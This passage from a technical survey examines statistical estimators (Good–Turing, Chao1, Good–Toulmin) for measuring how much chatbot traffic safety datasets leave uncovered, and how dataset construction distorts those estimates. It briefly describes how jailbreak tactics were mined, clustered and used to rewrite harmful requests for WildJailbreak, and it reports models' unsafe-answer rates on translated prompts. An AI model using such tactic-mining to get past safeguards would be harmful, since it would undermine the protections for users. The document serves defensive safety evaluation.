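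Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that the estimator's mean squared error on the worst possible distribution lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, apart from terms that vanish faster than 1/n. The lower figure comes from a distribution with about 1.17n equally likely kinds. For 10,000 prompts, the worst-case root-mean-square error is about 0.0079. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error exceeds 4.5 times its root-mean-square size in at most about 5% of samples, so the 95% margin is roughly 0.035 even in the worst case. They also prove that any method has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.25/n, so no other estimator can do dramatically better across all distributions.

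An analyst can get a narrower interval by assuming that the errors roughly follow a bell curve. Chang and colleagues study the interval

f1/n ± 1.96 × √(f1 + 2f2)/n,

which comes to 0.12 ± 0.0088 in the example, or 0.111 to 0.129. An older version by Esty subtracts f1²/n inside the square root and gives ±0.0084. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, Esty's interval was typically a little narrower but contained the true value less often, sometimes much less often, so the small saving doesn't seem worth having.

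The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few singletons, and if no kinds were seen exactly once or twice, the interval contains only zero. Chang and colleagues therefore use an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, whenever √(f1 + 2f2) is below 2. With no singletons, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.69/n, so a sample of about 3,700 prompts would put the limit at 0.001.

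| 95% interval | Margin in the example | Prompts needed for an upper limit of 0.001 with no singletons |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire, upper side only | +0.092 | 85 million |
| McAllester and Ortiz | ±0.051 | 26 million |
| Favaro and Naulet | +0.07 to +0.08 on the upper side | 580,000, if 1,000 kinds appear |
| Chang and colleagues, approximate | ±0.0088 | 3,700 |

The last row is probably the right one to use for a sample with 1,200 singletons. Chang and colleagues tested their rule for choosing between the two approximate intervals on simulated samples from evenly spread, rapidly falling and heavy-tailed distributions, with 5,000 samples per setting. The rule did well overall. The guaranteed intervals they tested contained the true value almost every time but were far wider than the approximate ones.

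With no singletons, though, the approximation can fail more often than its nominal error rate. Suppose one very common kind makes up nearly all traffic, and twelve rare kinds have a probability of 0.0004 each. In about 8.5% of samples of 10,000 prompts, at least one of the twelve is missing and none appears exactly once. The developer then computes an upper limit of 0.00037, while the true missing mass is at least 0.0004. The missing mass is supposed to exceed the upper limit in only 2.5% of samples. The excess here is small, but a developer who wants to certify a very small gap should not treat 3,700 prompts as equivalent to 26 million.

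The intervals can also fail on real text. Chang and colleagues split the tweets of the singer Ariana Grande at random into two parts and used the first to predict how often new and previously seen words would appear in the second. They did the same for the television host Jimmy Fallon. For words seen at least once, the results mostly fell within the predicted intervals. The main exception was new words, which appeared more often than the intervals allowed. Chang and colleagues suggest that some topics come up in a single tweet and then vanish, and people's questions to a chatbot may well do the same. None of the intervals in the table, including the guaranteed ones, allows for such clustering.

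### Why small masses are hard to estimate

The margins so far are absolute. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the true missing mass is 0.12, but it makes the estimate useless if the true value is 0.0001. Such small values matter for safety, because a chatbot that receives ten million prompts a day will receive about 1,000 a day from kinds with a combined probability of 0.0001. Its developer therefore cares about relative error, which is the error divided by the true missing mass.

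Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can make the relative error small for every distribution, however much data it has. More exactly, there is a fixed ε > 0 and a sequence of ever larger sample sizes such that, for any estimator, some distribution makes the relative error exceed ε with probability greater than ε at every sample size in the sequence.

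The proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample. The construction starts with kinds whose probabilities halve at each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and splits each kind after the first into two, one with three quarters of its probability and one with a quarter. Suppose a sample contains every kind before some pair, only one member of that pair, and none of the kinds after it. If the pair's combined probability is q, all the kinds after it together also have probability q.

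The missing mass is q/4 + q = 1.25q if the member that appeared is the larger one, and 0.75q + q = 1.75q if it is the smaller one. The sample looks the same in both cases, so an estimator must give the same answer. The best compromise is about 1.46q, which is off by a sixth of the true value either way. Collecting more prompts reveals which member of this pair is larger, but by then the same ambiguity exists for a rarer pair.

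Mossel and Ohannessian prove the theorem with very small constants (ε = 0.0001) and say they made no real effort to improve them, so it doesn't show that estimates are usually bad. But it does show that, without assuming something about the distribution, a developer can't guarantee that enough data will make the relative error as small as they like.

The most useful assumption is a heavy tail, meaning that the probabilities of rarer kinds fall slowly, roughly as a power of their rank. New rare kinds then keep appearing, so the number of singletons grows with the sample. The Good–Turing estimate depends on that number, and larger counts are relatively more stable, so its relative error shrinks. If the probabilities instead halve at each step, the expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 however large the sample gets. Mossel and Ohannessian cite earlier proofs that the Good–Turing estimate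 achieves small relative error for power-law tails but not when the probabilities halve. Their own theorem shows that this failure isn't specific to the Good–Turing estimator.

The Good–Turing estimate is less precise, relative to its size, when the sample shows a small gap. In the running example, with 1,200 singletons, the typical error of 0.0043 is less than 4% of the estimate. Suppose the developer instead used broader kinds and found 12 singletons and 4 kinds seen twice. The estimate would be 0.0012, with an approximate interval from 0.0003 to 0.0021, so the upper end would be more than six times the lower. This is a drawback in safety work, where a developer may hope to show that the gap is small.

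This problem can be hard to see in simulations. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) compares the Good–Turing estimate with the true missing mass over 100 trials on each of two distributions, one uniform and one whose probabilities fall by 5% at each step. In both cases the two curves stay close in absolute terms, but once they are near zero, their ratio is hard to judge from the plot.

A developer can also assume a specific formula for the tail. Mossel and Ohannessian show that this can make small relative error possible even for some light-tailed distributions. But the sample contains almost no information about kinds much rarer than 1/n, so the estimate depends on a formula the developer can hardly check.

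### What better estimators would change

*How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that the expected missing mass is an alternating sum of the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, each divided by the number of ways to choose that many prompts from n, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially. Good–Turing keeps only the first term, which leaves it with a small bias. Using all the terms almost eliminates this bias, but in the example it changes the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.119992. When Lee and Böhme tested the full sum on samples of 100 from 100 equally likely kinds, its mean squared error was very slightly higher than Good–Turing's, because nearly all the error comes from chance variation between samples.

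Their second method reduces that variation. The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, and each gives a different estimator. Lee and Böhme search for the one with the smallest mean squared error using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best. Scoring the candidates requires a guess at the true distribution, which the algorithm builds from the sample using Good–Turing for the probabilities and the Chao1 method for the number of unseen kinds.

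They tested the search on six distributions with 100 kinds each. The new estimator's mean squared error averaged 76% of Good–Turing's for samples of 50, 79% for samples of 100 and 87% for samples of 200. At the two larger sizes, it beat Good–Turing in 93% of runs.

If a reduction to 80% held in the running example, the typical error would fall from 0.0043 to about 0.0039. Even that may be optimistic, because the advantage shrinks as samples grow. When Lee and Böhme adapted estimators found on 100 observations to samples of 1,000, the mean squared error was between 95% and 99% of Good–Turing's. On data about how often characters speak in Shakespeare's plays, the ratio was 71% for samples of 100 and 98% for samples of 500. Tuning an estimator to one sample is also risky. One found on a very uneven distribution did much worse on a uniform one. The method looks more useful for a developer with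 100 expensive expert labels than for one with 10,000 prompts.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, also focus on small samples, where the number of singletons can change a lot by chance. They call estimates from such samples fragile and pull them towards 0.5, the value that expresses the least commitment. To do this, they multiply the log-odds of the estimate x, ln(x/(1 − x)), by a/(1 + a), where a falls from 100 towards 37 as singletons account for more of the probability that the sample covers.

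Across 360 experiments with samples of 25 to 1,000, the corrected estimate did about as well as Good–Turing on artificial distributions overall and somewhat better on some samples of real text. In one example with 15 answers from a language model, the correction raised the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204, and the assumed true value was 0.210.

In the running example, the correction would raise the estimate from 0.12 to about 0.122, and to at most 0.126 for any a in its range. Both changes are smaller than the approximate margin of 0.0088. When there are no singletons, the estimate is zero and the correction leaves it at zero, because multiplying log-odds of minus infinity doesn't change them. This is the case in which a developer most needs to know how far to trust the estimate.

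For safety, it may be more useful to estimate how common the most common missed kind could be. A missing mass of 0.12 could consist of a million very rare kinds or a few fairly common ones, and a common one would be much more urgent to find. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) derive upper limits on the probability of the most common missed kind in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. In their model, each sampled item can belong to several kinds at once, as when a prompt is in Spanish, contains code and asks about medicine. They assume that the kinds occur independently, which would often be false for labels like these.

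When every prompt has exactly one kind, a simple argument gives nearly the same limit. At most 1,000 kinds can have a probability of 0.001 or more, because probabilities sum to 1. A sample of 10,000 prompts misses a given one of these kinds with probability at most 0.999^10,000 (about 0.000045), so the chance that it misses at least one of them is at most 4.5%. So with 95% confidence, no unseen kind in the running example has a probability above about 0.001, and Colombi and colleagues' formula gives the same figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses essentially this argument in one of its proofs.

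The estimate is still 0.12. If the missing mass really is that large, it must be spread over at least 120 kinds of prompt. On a service with ten million prompts a day, a single overlooked kind could still account for 10,000 of them.

Colombi and colleagues also turn their limits into a rule for when to stop sampling. The developer chooses a probability too large to overlook and keeps collecting until the upper limit falls below it. In simulations, their rule stayed reliable when they added spurious rare categories to imitate laboratory errors, whereas common rules based on estimated coverage sometimes stopped too early or required much more data. Mislabelled prompts could produce the same kind of spurious category. By the simple argument above, about 122,000 independent prompts would be enough to show that no unseen kind has a probability above 0.0001. This takes far fewer prompts than showing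 that all unseen kinds together have a small probability, but the limit applies to each kind separately, and a very large number of them could still make up a substantial share of the traffic.

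## Estimating how many kinds remain and what more data would cover

The missing mass is the total probability of the unseen kinds, so it doesn't determine how many there are. In the running example of 10,000 logged prompts, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.12. Suppose the chatbot's users also send a million other kinds of prompt, so rare that together they account for one prompt in 10,000. These would raise the missing mass by about 0.0001 and the number of unseen kinds by about a million.

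A developer needs the probability to judge how often users will send something the safety data lacks. The number of missing kinds matters more for planning data collection, because somebody has to find each one and write safe answers for it. The probability can be low even when many kinds are missing. *Knowing when to stop* (Hajič and Moss, 2025) estimates that a catalogue of Gregorian chant held at most 56% of the chants for the Divine Office (the daily round of prayers), with at least 20,661 missing. Yet only about 5% of the records that cataloguers added each year were of chants new to the catalogue.

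### A minimum number of unseen kinds

The usual estimate of the number of unseen kinds is Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. It uses only the singletons and the kinds seen twice:

number of unseen kinds ≥ f1²/(2·f2).

In the running example, with f1 = 1,200 and f2 = 400, this gives 1,440,000/800 = 1,800.

The formula is easiest to derive when all kinds are equally common, so that each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the number of kinds seen once is λ times the number not seen, and the number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. With 1,200 kinds seen once and 400 seen twice, λ is 2 × 400/1,200, or two thirds. The number of unseen kinds is then 1,200 divided by two thirds, which is 1,800.

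Some kinds are more common than others in practice. The kinds that appeared once are, on average, more common than the ones that didn't appear, so two thirds is too high a λ for the unseen kinds, and there must be more than 1,800 of them. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* (Chiu, 2023) gives the formal version. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen kinds is at least the square of the expected f1 divided by twice the expected f2, with equality when all kinds are equally common. Kinds common enough to appear dozens of times hardly affect either side, so the two sides are nearly equal if just the rare kinds are equally common. The inequality holds for expected values, so the estimate from a single sample can still be too high by chance.

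To check how unequal the kinds are in frequency, a developer can compute 3·f3/f2 and 4·f4/f3, which would also be about two thirds if all kinds were equally common. In the example they are 1.5 and 2.4, so the true number of unseen kinds is probably well above 1,800. How far above depends on the assumptions. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) lists two formulas that assume the kinds' frequencies follow a gamma distribution. For the example, Chiu's formula gives 2,700 unseen kinds, and an older one by Lanumteang and Böhning gives 4,050.

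No amount of data gives an upper limit without some such assumption, because there could always be infinitely many kinds too rare to turn up, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) point out in *Estimating the number of unseen species*. Researchers who estimate the total therefore usually assume that no kind has a probability below some known minimum. *Saved in translation?*, a study of medieval French and Dutch literature, instead uses Chao1 because it considers a reliable lower bound more useful than an inaccurate point estimate. That is reasonable for literary history, but a lower bound is less helpful in safety work. It can warn that many kinds remain, but it can't show that few do.

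Schmitz and Rahmann tested Chao1 and many other estimators on nine simulated populations, each with 10,000 species and 100,000 individuals. With samples of 1% to 5% of the population, Chao1's estimates were often far too low, especially when some species were much more common than others. They also warn that such methods need an accurate count of singletons, and in biology sequencing errors inflate that count. Mislabelled prompts distort Chao1 more than the Good–Turing estimate, because Chao1 squares the number of singletons. In the example, 100 false singletons would raise the Good–Turing estimate by 8% and Chao1 by 17%, from 1,800 to about 2,113.

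### What the next batch would add

A developer with a budget for more prompts doesn't need the total number of kinds. They need to know how many new ones a batch of a given size would reveal. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a general answer in 1956. For a second sample t times as large as the first, the expected number of new kinds is

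f1·t − f2·t² + f3·t³ − f4·t⁴ + …

For Corbet's butterflies t is 1, and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on comes to 75.

The series follows from the same Poisson model. A kind that appears λ times on average in the first sample is absent from it with probability e^(−λ) and present in the second with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Expanding the second probability as a power series in λt, multiplying by the first, and summing over all kinds gives one term for each expected value of f1, f2, f3 and so on. For a single further prompt, t is 1/n, and the first term is f1/n, the Good–Turing estimate.

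Suppose the developer in the running example considers logging another 5,000 prompts, so that t = 0.5. The first four terms, 600 − 100 + 25 − 7.5, give about 518 new kinds. About 600 of the 5,000 prompts should belong to kinds missing from the original sample, but some of those kinds will appear more than once.

The series also predicts how far the missing mass would fall. Its slope at t, divided by n, is the expected missing mass after the extra data:

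(f1 − 2·f2·t + 3·f3·t² − 4·f4·t³ + …)/n.

At t = 0.5 the first four terms give 0.089, so 5,000 more prompts, with safe answers written for each new kind, would reduce the uncovered mass from 0.12 to about 0.09. This is probably the most useful calculation in the section for deciding whether to pay for more data, and it uses only the counts already in hand.

Orlitsky and colleagues report that, for t up to 1, the typical error in the number of new kinds is at most about √n × t, ignoring a constant factor. Here, √n × t is 50 kinds.

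### Beyond twice the sample

The series becomes unreliable when t is above 1. At t = 3, the first four terms are 3,600 − 3,600 + 5,400 − 9,720, which add up to −4,320 new kinds. If 80 kinds appeared five times, adding the fifth term would raise the total to 15,120, even though only about 3,600 of the 30,000 new prompts should belong to unseen kinds.

The full series is still right on average in the Poisson model, but chance variation ruins it because the weights grow as powers of t. At t = 3, a single kind that appeared ten times would lower the estimate by 59,049. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, attribute the contrast with Good–Turing to stability. Removing one prompt barely changes f1/n, but the Good–Toulmin weights can greatly magnify the effect of removing it when the new sample is at least as large as the old one.

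Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms doesn't solve the problem. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that, for any t above 1 and any cutoff, some distribution leaves a large error however much data there is. But the error tends to alternate between too high and too low as the cutoff moves, so they average over many cutoffs, and the errors partly cancel. This amounts to multiplying each term by the probability that a randomly drawn cutoff comes no earlier than that term. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had reached one version of this method by a different route in 1976, without a proof that it worked for t above 1.

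The best version that Orlitsky and colleagues analyse draws the cutoff from a binomial distribution. For n = 10,000 and t = 3, their method uses five trials, each with a success probability of 0.4. The calculation below again uses the hypothetical count of 80 kinds that appeared five times.

| Times seen | Kinds | Weight in the plain series | Probability of keeping the term | Contribution after smoothing |
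|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3 | 0.922 | 3,320 |
| 2 | 400 | −9 | 0.663 | −2,387 |
| 3 | 200 | 27 | 0.317 | 1,714 |
| 4 | 120 | −81 | 0.087 | −846 |
| 5 | 80 | 243 | 0.010 | 199 |

The total is about 2,000 new kinds, which is at least possible, but it is a rough figure. For this sample size, the paper's general error bound allows a typical error of about 3,600 kinds. Using the example's own counts in the bound reduces this to about 1,200.

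Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothing works for t up to a constant times log n, and that no estimator works beyond that range for every distribution. The constant depends on how much error one accepts. They measure error relative to the number of new prompts, t·n, which is a lenient standard when most new prompts belong to familiar kinds. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million raises its natural logarithm from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times as much data extends the range by only half.

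Even within the range, greater accuracy requires much more data. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) establishes the fastest rate at which error can shrink as data grows for each t, up to logarithmic factors. Up to t = 1, halving the typical relative error takes about four times as much data. At t = 3 it takes about 16 times as much, and at t = 9 about 1,000 times.

The simulations by Schmitz and Rahmann are consistent with this limit. A 1% sample of their populations has 1,000 individuals, so estimating the whole population means extrapolating to t = 99, far beyond the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7. The smoothed estimators strongly overestimated the number of species from samples that small. A formula error may also have contributed, since one of the two smoothing formulas in the review lacks a logarithm that Orlitsky and colleagues include. If the software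 also omitted the logarithm, it would have left the series almost unsmoothed.

### Counting theorems and forecasting templates

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, from June 2025, uses the smoothed series to estimate how many theorems a language model can output but hasn't yet. The researchers sent each model the same request 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same webpage. They then used Efron–Thisted smoothing to estimate how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many requests.

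OpenAI's GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868. Including unseen theorems, the estimated totals were 1,189 for GPT-4o and 1,064 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reversed the order. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 100 of an estimated 515.

The researchers also tested the method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the responses to predict how many theorems would appear only in the rest. Over 100 random shuffles, the predictions were close to the true counts. This is good evidence that the method works for t up to 3, but the published totals use t = 100, which is far above the logarithm of 600,000 answers, about 13.

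The researchers chose t = 100 because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. But the estimates would have levelled off for any data, because each weight approaches a limit as t grows with the number of trials k held fixed. The weight on singletons approaches k, for example, and the weight on kinds seen twice approaches −k(k − 1)/2. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the models had run out of theorems. The totals also changed with the wording of the request and the number of theorems it asked for, so they are better read as estimates of what a model can produce from a particular prompt than of what it could produce across all prompts.

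*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, October 2026) studies AI agents that store a chain of reasoning and reuse it when a similar question arrives. It estimates the probability that the next question needs a chain the agent hasn't met before, instead of the number of kinds. How much reuse saves depends on this probability. The data are 106,173 questions from KQA Pro and 19,938 from MuSiQue, two public collections of questions that take several steps to answer. Replacing names and other details with placeholders left 45,544 and 10,686 distinct reasoning templates, respectively.

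They then processed the questions in 100 random orders and compared a running Good–Turing estimate with the measured coverage gap, the share of questions whose template hadn't yet appeared often enough. The median relative error was between 0.4% and 3.4% across the settings they tried, and between 2.1% and 3.4% when one earlier appearance was enough. Both collections have heavy tails, and theory predicts a small relative error in that case. The result supports using f1/n to estimate the current gap, but the experiment didn't test the Good–Toulmin series.

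The gap itself closed slowly. Late in the streams, it fell roughly as the number of questions to the power −0.19 for KQA Pro and −0.21 for MuSiQue. At those rates, halving it takes about 38 and 27 times as many questions, respectively. A developer can estimate the current exponent from their own counts as approximately −2·f2/f1. In the running example, this is −0.67, so the gap would at first close much faster than in the template streams, though that rate may not last.

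Both studies had an easier task than a developer with safety data. The researchers had a simple rule for deciding whether two theorems or two templates were the same, but nobody has an equally clear rule for harmful requests. They also controlled the sampling. They could repeat one request 30,000 times, or shuffle a finished collection so that the early questions were a random sample of the whole, and then check their predictions against the rest. A developer can run the same check on logged prompts by using one random half to predict how many new kinds appear in the other. The same check on the safety examples would test only whether half of what the developer wrote predicts the other half, and users may send something quite different.

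## Where safety datasets break the sampling assumptions

In the running example, a developer drew 10,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's logs and used them as the entire safety dataset. Real developers decide which harms to cover, have a language model write most of the requests, throw out near-duplicates and balance what remains. These steps make sense for training, but they change the number of singletons for reasons unrelated to what users send.

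### How developers build the public sets

The Tülu 3 mixture is unusually well documented because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and explained how it chose them. *Tulu 3* lists three safety sources for supervised fine-tuning: 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot. The developers selected safety prompts "to maximize coverage, diversity, and balance", whereas a random sample of traffic would contain mostly common requests and few rare ones.

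In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe how they assembled the 86,759 training items of WildGuardMix. They generated harmful requests across 13 subcategories of harm and had GPT-4 write harmless requests that look dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects. They then produced disguised versions of both and chose how many of each type to keep. Only 1,888 items, about 2%, come from real chat logs, and these were chosen so that half are harmful, a far higher share than in the Claude.ai sample.

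WildJailbreak draws more on real users, but selectively. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how GPT-4 wrote 50,050 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and how filters removed those that overlapped in wording or posed no harm. To disguise the requests, the researchers collected about 16,850 jailbreak attempts from two public chat logs, extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, and grouped these into 5,688 clusters. Language models then rewrote each request using two to seven tactics from the 500 most frequent clusters. Finally, the researchers thinned out prompts with common openings such as "Imagine".

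The limit of 500 excludes the 5,188 rarest clusters, so most of the rare kinds that the Good–Turing estimate depends on never enter the dataset. The finished set has 82,728 disguised harmful requests with at least two tactics each, so each of the 500 clusters appears more than 300 times on average. An analyst who counted tactics in it would probably get an estimate close to zero, even though the researchers had found thousands of tactics that they left out.

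CoCoNot starts from a taxonomy of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. Besides unsafe requests, the taxonomy includes requests that are incomplete, that the model can't support, that have no definite answer, or that treat the model as a person. Tülu 3 also removed 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak because the prompts overlapped with its safety tests, so the small share it removed wasn't random.

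### How to get an estimate of one, or zero

If a developer removes duplicates until one example of each kind is left, every kind becomes a singleton. Then f1 equals n and the Good–Turing estimate is 1, whatever it was before.

Suppose the developer writes 100 request templates and paraphrases each of them 100 times. If paraphrases count as the same kind, every kind appears 100 times, so there are no singletons and the estimate is 0. The approximate interval from the section on margins of error puts the 95% upper limit at 0.00037, even though the dataset contains only 100 different requests.

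| How the developer makes the dataset | Prompts | Singletons | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws prompts at random from logs (the running example) | 10,000 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| Keeps one prompt of each kind | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Paraphrases 100 templates 100 times each | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Combines the last two sets, with no kinds in common | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

Only the first row depends on what users send. The last may be the most misleading, because 0.5 looks like a plausible measurement.

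Heavy deduplication is common. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and reduced them to 40,961 by removing exact and near duplicates. If each remaining instruction represents one kind, fewer than 40,961 of the original instructions can have been singletons, so the estimate for the original collection was below 0.08. After deduplication, every instruction is a singleton and the estimate is 1. They then kept the 2,368 examples whose answers received full marks from GPT-4o, and trimmed these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from over-represented sources and categories. The estimate is still 1, yet training on the 1,000 examples improved safety by an average of 40% across five reasoning models.

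Other developers use different filtering rules, which affect the counts differently. *ExpGuard* (2026) removes prompts whose cosine similarity to another prompt exceeds 0.9. This leaves 21,734 of 30,007 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset and 6,427 of 42,537 from HH-RLHF. Some of the HH-RLHF reduction may come from overlap, since Aegis 2.0 already includes HH-RLHF prompts. *SEA-Guard* (2026) discards examples that a simple classifier can confidently label from their words alone, which reduces a million examples per language to 870,000. That rule mostly removes stock phrasing, so it probably makes rare kinds of examples look more common than they were.

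Repetition also remains in many datasets. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that most sentences in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, restate the same harmful actions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) found the same raw text recycled across supposedly separate datasets. Merging datasets can add to this repetition, because a prompt that appears once in each of two datasets is no longer a singleton when a developer combines them.

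*How I Aligned Your Model* makes the most systematic use of templates. It expands 2,500 English prompts into MSafeTemp, a dataset of 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. It replaces the harmful words in each prompt with blanks, translates the resulting template, and adds two paraphrases. It then fills the blanks in each version five times, producing up to 15 harmful variants per original prompt and language. If all descendants of one English prompt count as the same kind, there are essentially no singletons, so the estimate is about zero.

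An analyst could instead define kinds by the words that fill the blanks. The harmful blanks received over 2.8 million distinct entries, about 70% of all entries. So between about 40% and 70% of all entries occur exactly once, which puts the estimate between about 0.4 and 0.7. The makers chose the number of paraphrases and fills because adding more brought little extra diversity. That criterion is sensible for deciding how much data to generate, but it has no connection to how often people ask for these things.

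### Inputs the source cannot produce

Random sampling doesn't help if the developer samples from only part of the traffic. Suppose the developer of the toy chatbot from the first section can sample only the English-language logs. As the sample grows, all three English kinds appear many times and the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero. The 19% of traffic that is in Spanish remains uncovered. If Spanish made up 60% of traffic, the developer's sample would look the same, so no calculation on that sample could reveal the difference.

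Statisticians call this support mismatch. Pal and Bhattacharya express it by splitting the deployment distribution into a part that the source can produce and a part to which the source gives zero probability. The second part, they write, "cannot be recovered from" the source. If it has total probability s, and the source matches deployment everywhere else, then

uncovered mass = s + (1 − s) × missing mass under the source.

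With a missing mass of 0.02, the uncovered mass could be anything from 0.02 to 1, depending on s.

Language is the easiest mismatch to document. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no examples about self-harm or sexual content written natively in Hausa or Swahili. Translated examples exist for some topics, but when one project used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, only the Swahili text met the project's standard for translation quality.

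The effect of a language mismatch varies between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that Olmo 3.1, an open model, gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful English prompts but to 13.7% of their translations. For Llama 3.3, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. An English-only sample would not reveal either change.

The format of the source also limits what a dataset can contain. *WildTeaming at Scale* took its jailbreak attempts only from conversations that had a single user message and that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. The collection therefore excludes jailbreaks that build up over several messages and jailbreaks that the filter missed. A collection of single requests also contains nothing like some of the inputs an agent may receive, such as a web page that a new tool returns forty steps into a task.

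When a language model writes the safety prompts, the prompts are samples from that model under particular instructions. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies systems that generate items, keep the good ones and retrain on them. It points out that the Good–Turing estimate for one batch concerns what the current generator could still produce outside that batch, not what remains undiscovered overall. A low estimate for harmful requests written by GPT-4 may therefore mean only that GPT-4 has started to repeat itself.

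### Traffic that changes

Even a perfect random sample describes only the period it came from. The standard measure of change since then is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of inputs. This distance can't be determined from the old sample alone. If it is 0.1, the uncovered mass can have risen or fallen by at most 0.1, so the uncovered mass of 0.12 in the running example could now be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.22.

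Safety data can stay in use for years. The tactics in WildJailbreak come from chat logs that predate June 2024. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, October 2026) trained 150 small models on the same three Tülu 3 safety sources, which include WildJailbreak. That suits a controlled experiment, but a developer who trained a public chatbot this way would be relying on attack tactics from more than two years earlier.

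A developer with dated logs can look for drift by splitting them by date, as Pal and Bhattacharya did with their purchasing records. The check described in the previous section, which uses one random half of the logs to predict the other, can't detect drift because both halves mix old and new prompts. The developer could count how many of the latest month's prompts belong to kinds absent from earlier months, and compare that count with the one from a random split of the same sizes. A clearly higher count in the split by date would suggest that users' requests are changing. Splitting by date can't anticipate a change that hasn't begun, such as the release of a new tool next month.

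### Prompts from the same conversation

People tend to stay on one subject for several messages, so the prompts in a conversation are not independent. This can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. Suppose users choose among a million equally common kinds of request, and each message in a log has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the one before. A log of 10,000 messages then contains only about 1,000 kinds, and the missing mass is about 0.999. But a message's kind is normally a singleton only if the messages just before and after it are of other kinds. About 0.1 × 0.1 of the messages meet this condition, so the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.01.

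This example is adapted from Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj's *Just Wing It* (2024). They study Markov chains, sequences where the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. If the chain changes state with probability p of at most 1/4, and the number of possible kinds is large enough compared with the sample, the expected missing mass is at least 3/4. The expected Good–Turing estimate is at most p. A longer log doesn't fix the error if the number of kinds grows with it.

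They fix this by adjusting the leave-one-out argument to remove each message together with its neighbours on both sides. A message counts as new if its kind doesn't occur outside that window. In the example above, ignoring 63 messages on each side raises the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.997, which is very close to the true value.

The window has to be at least as long as the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the chain's state barely depends on where it started. Pananjady and colleagues prove that, with a suitable window, the mean squared error is at most about the mixing time divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the example the mixing time is between 5 and 20 messages, so the 10,000 logged messages are equivalent to roughly 500 to 2,000 independent prompts.

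Dependence isn't always this harmful. Pananjady and colleagues also tried the method on Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, using stretches of up to 19,200 words to estimate how much of the novel's text consists of words that don't appear in the stretch. The error was similar for every window they tried and for the ordinary Good–Turing estimate, which removes no neighbours. This is probably because a novelist rarely writes the same word many times in a row. A chat log sorted by topic is probably much more like the chain that stays put.

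Chat logs also divide naturally into conversations and users, which simplifies the correction. The analyst can leave out one conversation at a time, or all of one user's conversations if people return to the same subjects. Leaving out whole users is probably better for donated chat histories, where each person contributes many conversations. Dependence is harder to correct for in automated jailbreak searches, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. The next section covers the closest evidence on that problem, which comes from software testing.

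### Sampling real traffic instead

A developer who can sample real traffic can estimate the uncovered mass directly, without a species estimator. They can draw fresh prompts at random, sort them into kinds by the same rule used for the safety data, and count the prompts whose kind has no safety example. If 180 of 1,000 prompts meet that condition, the estimated uncovered mass is 18%. The standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82/1,000), or about 0.012, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 20%.

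Checking fresh prompts against the safety dataset works however the developer made the data. Once the dataset is fixed, the probability that a fresh prompt is of an uncovered kind is exactly the uncovered mass. Deduplication and templates no longer matter, because the calculation uses only whether a kind has an example, not how many it has.

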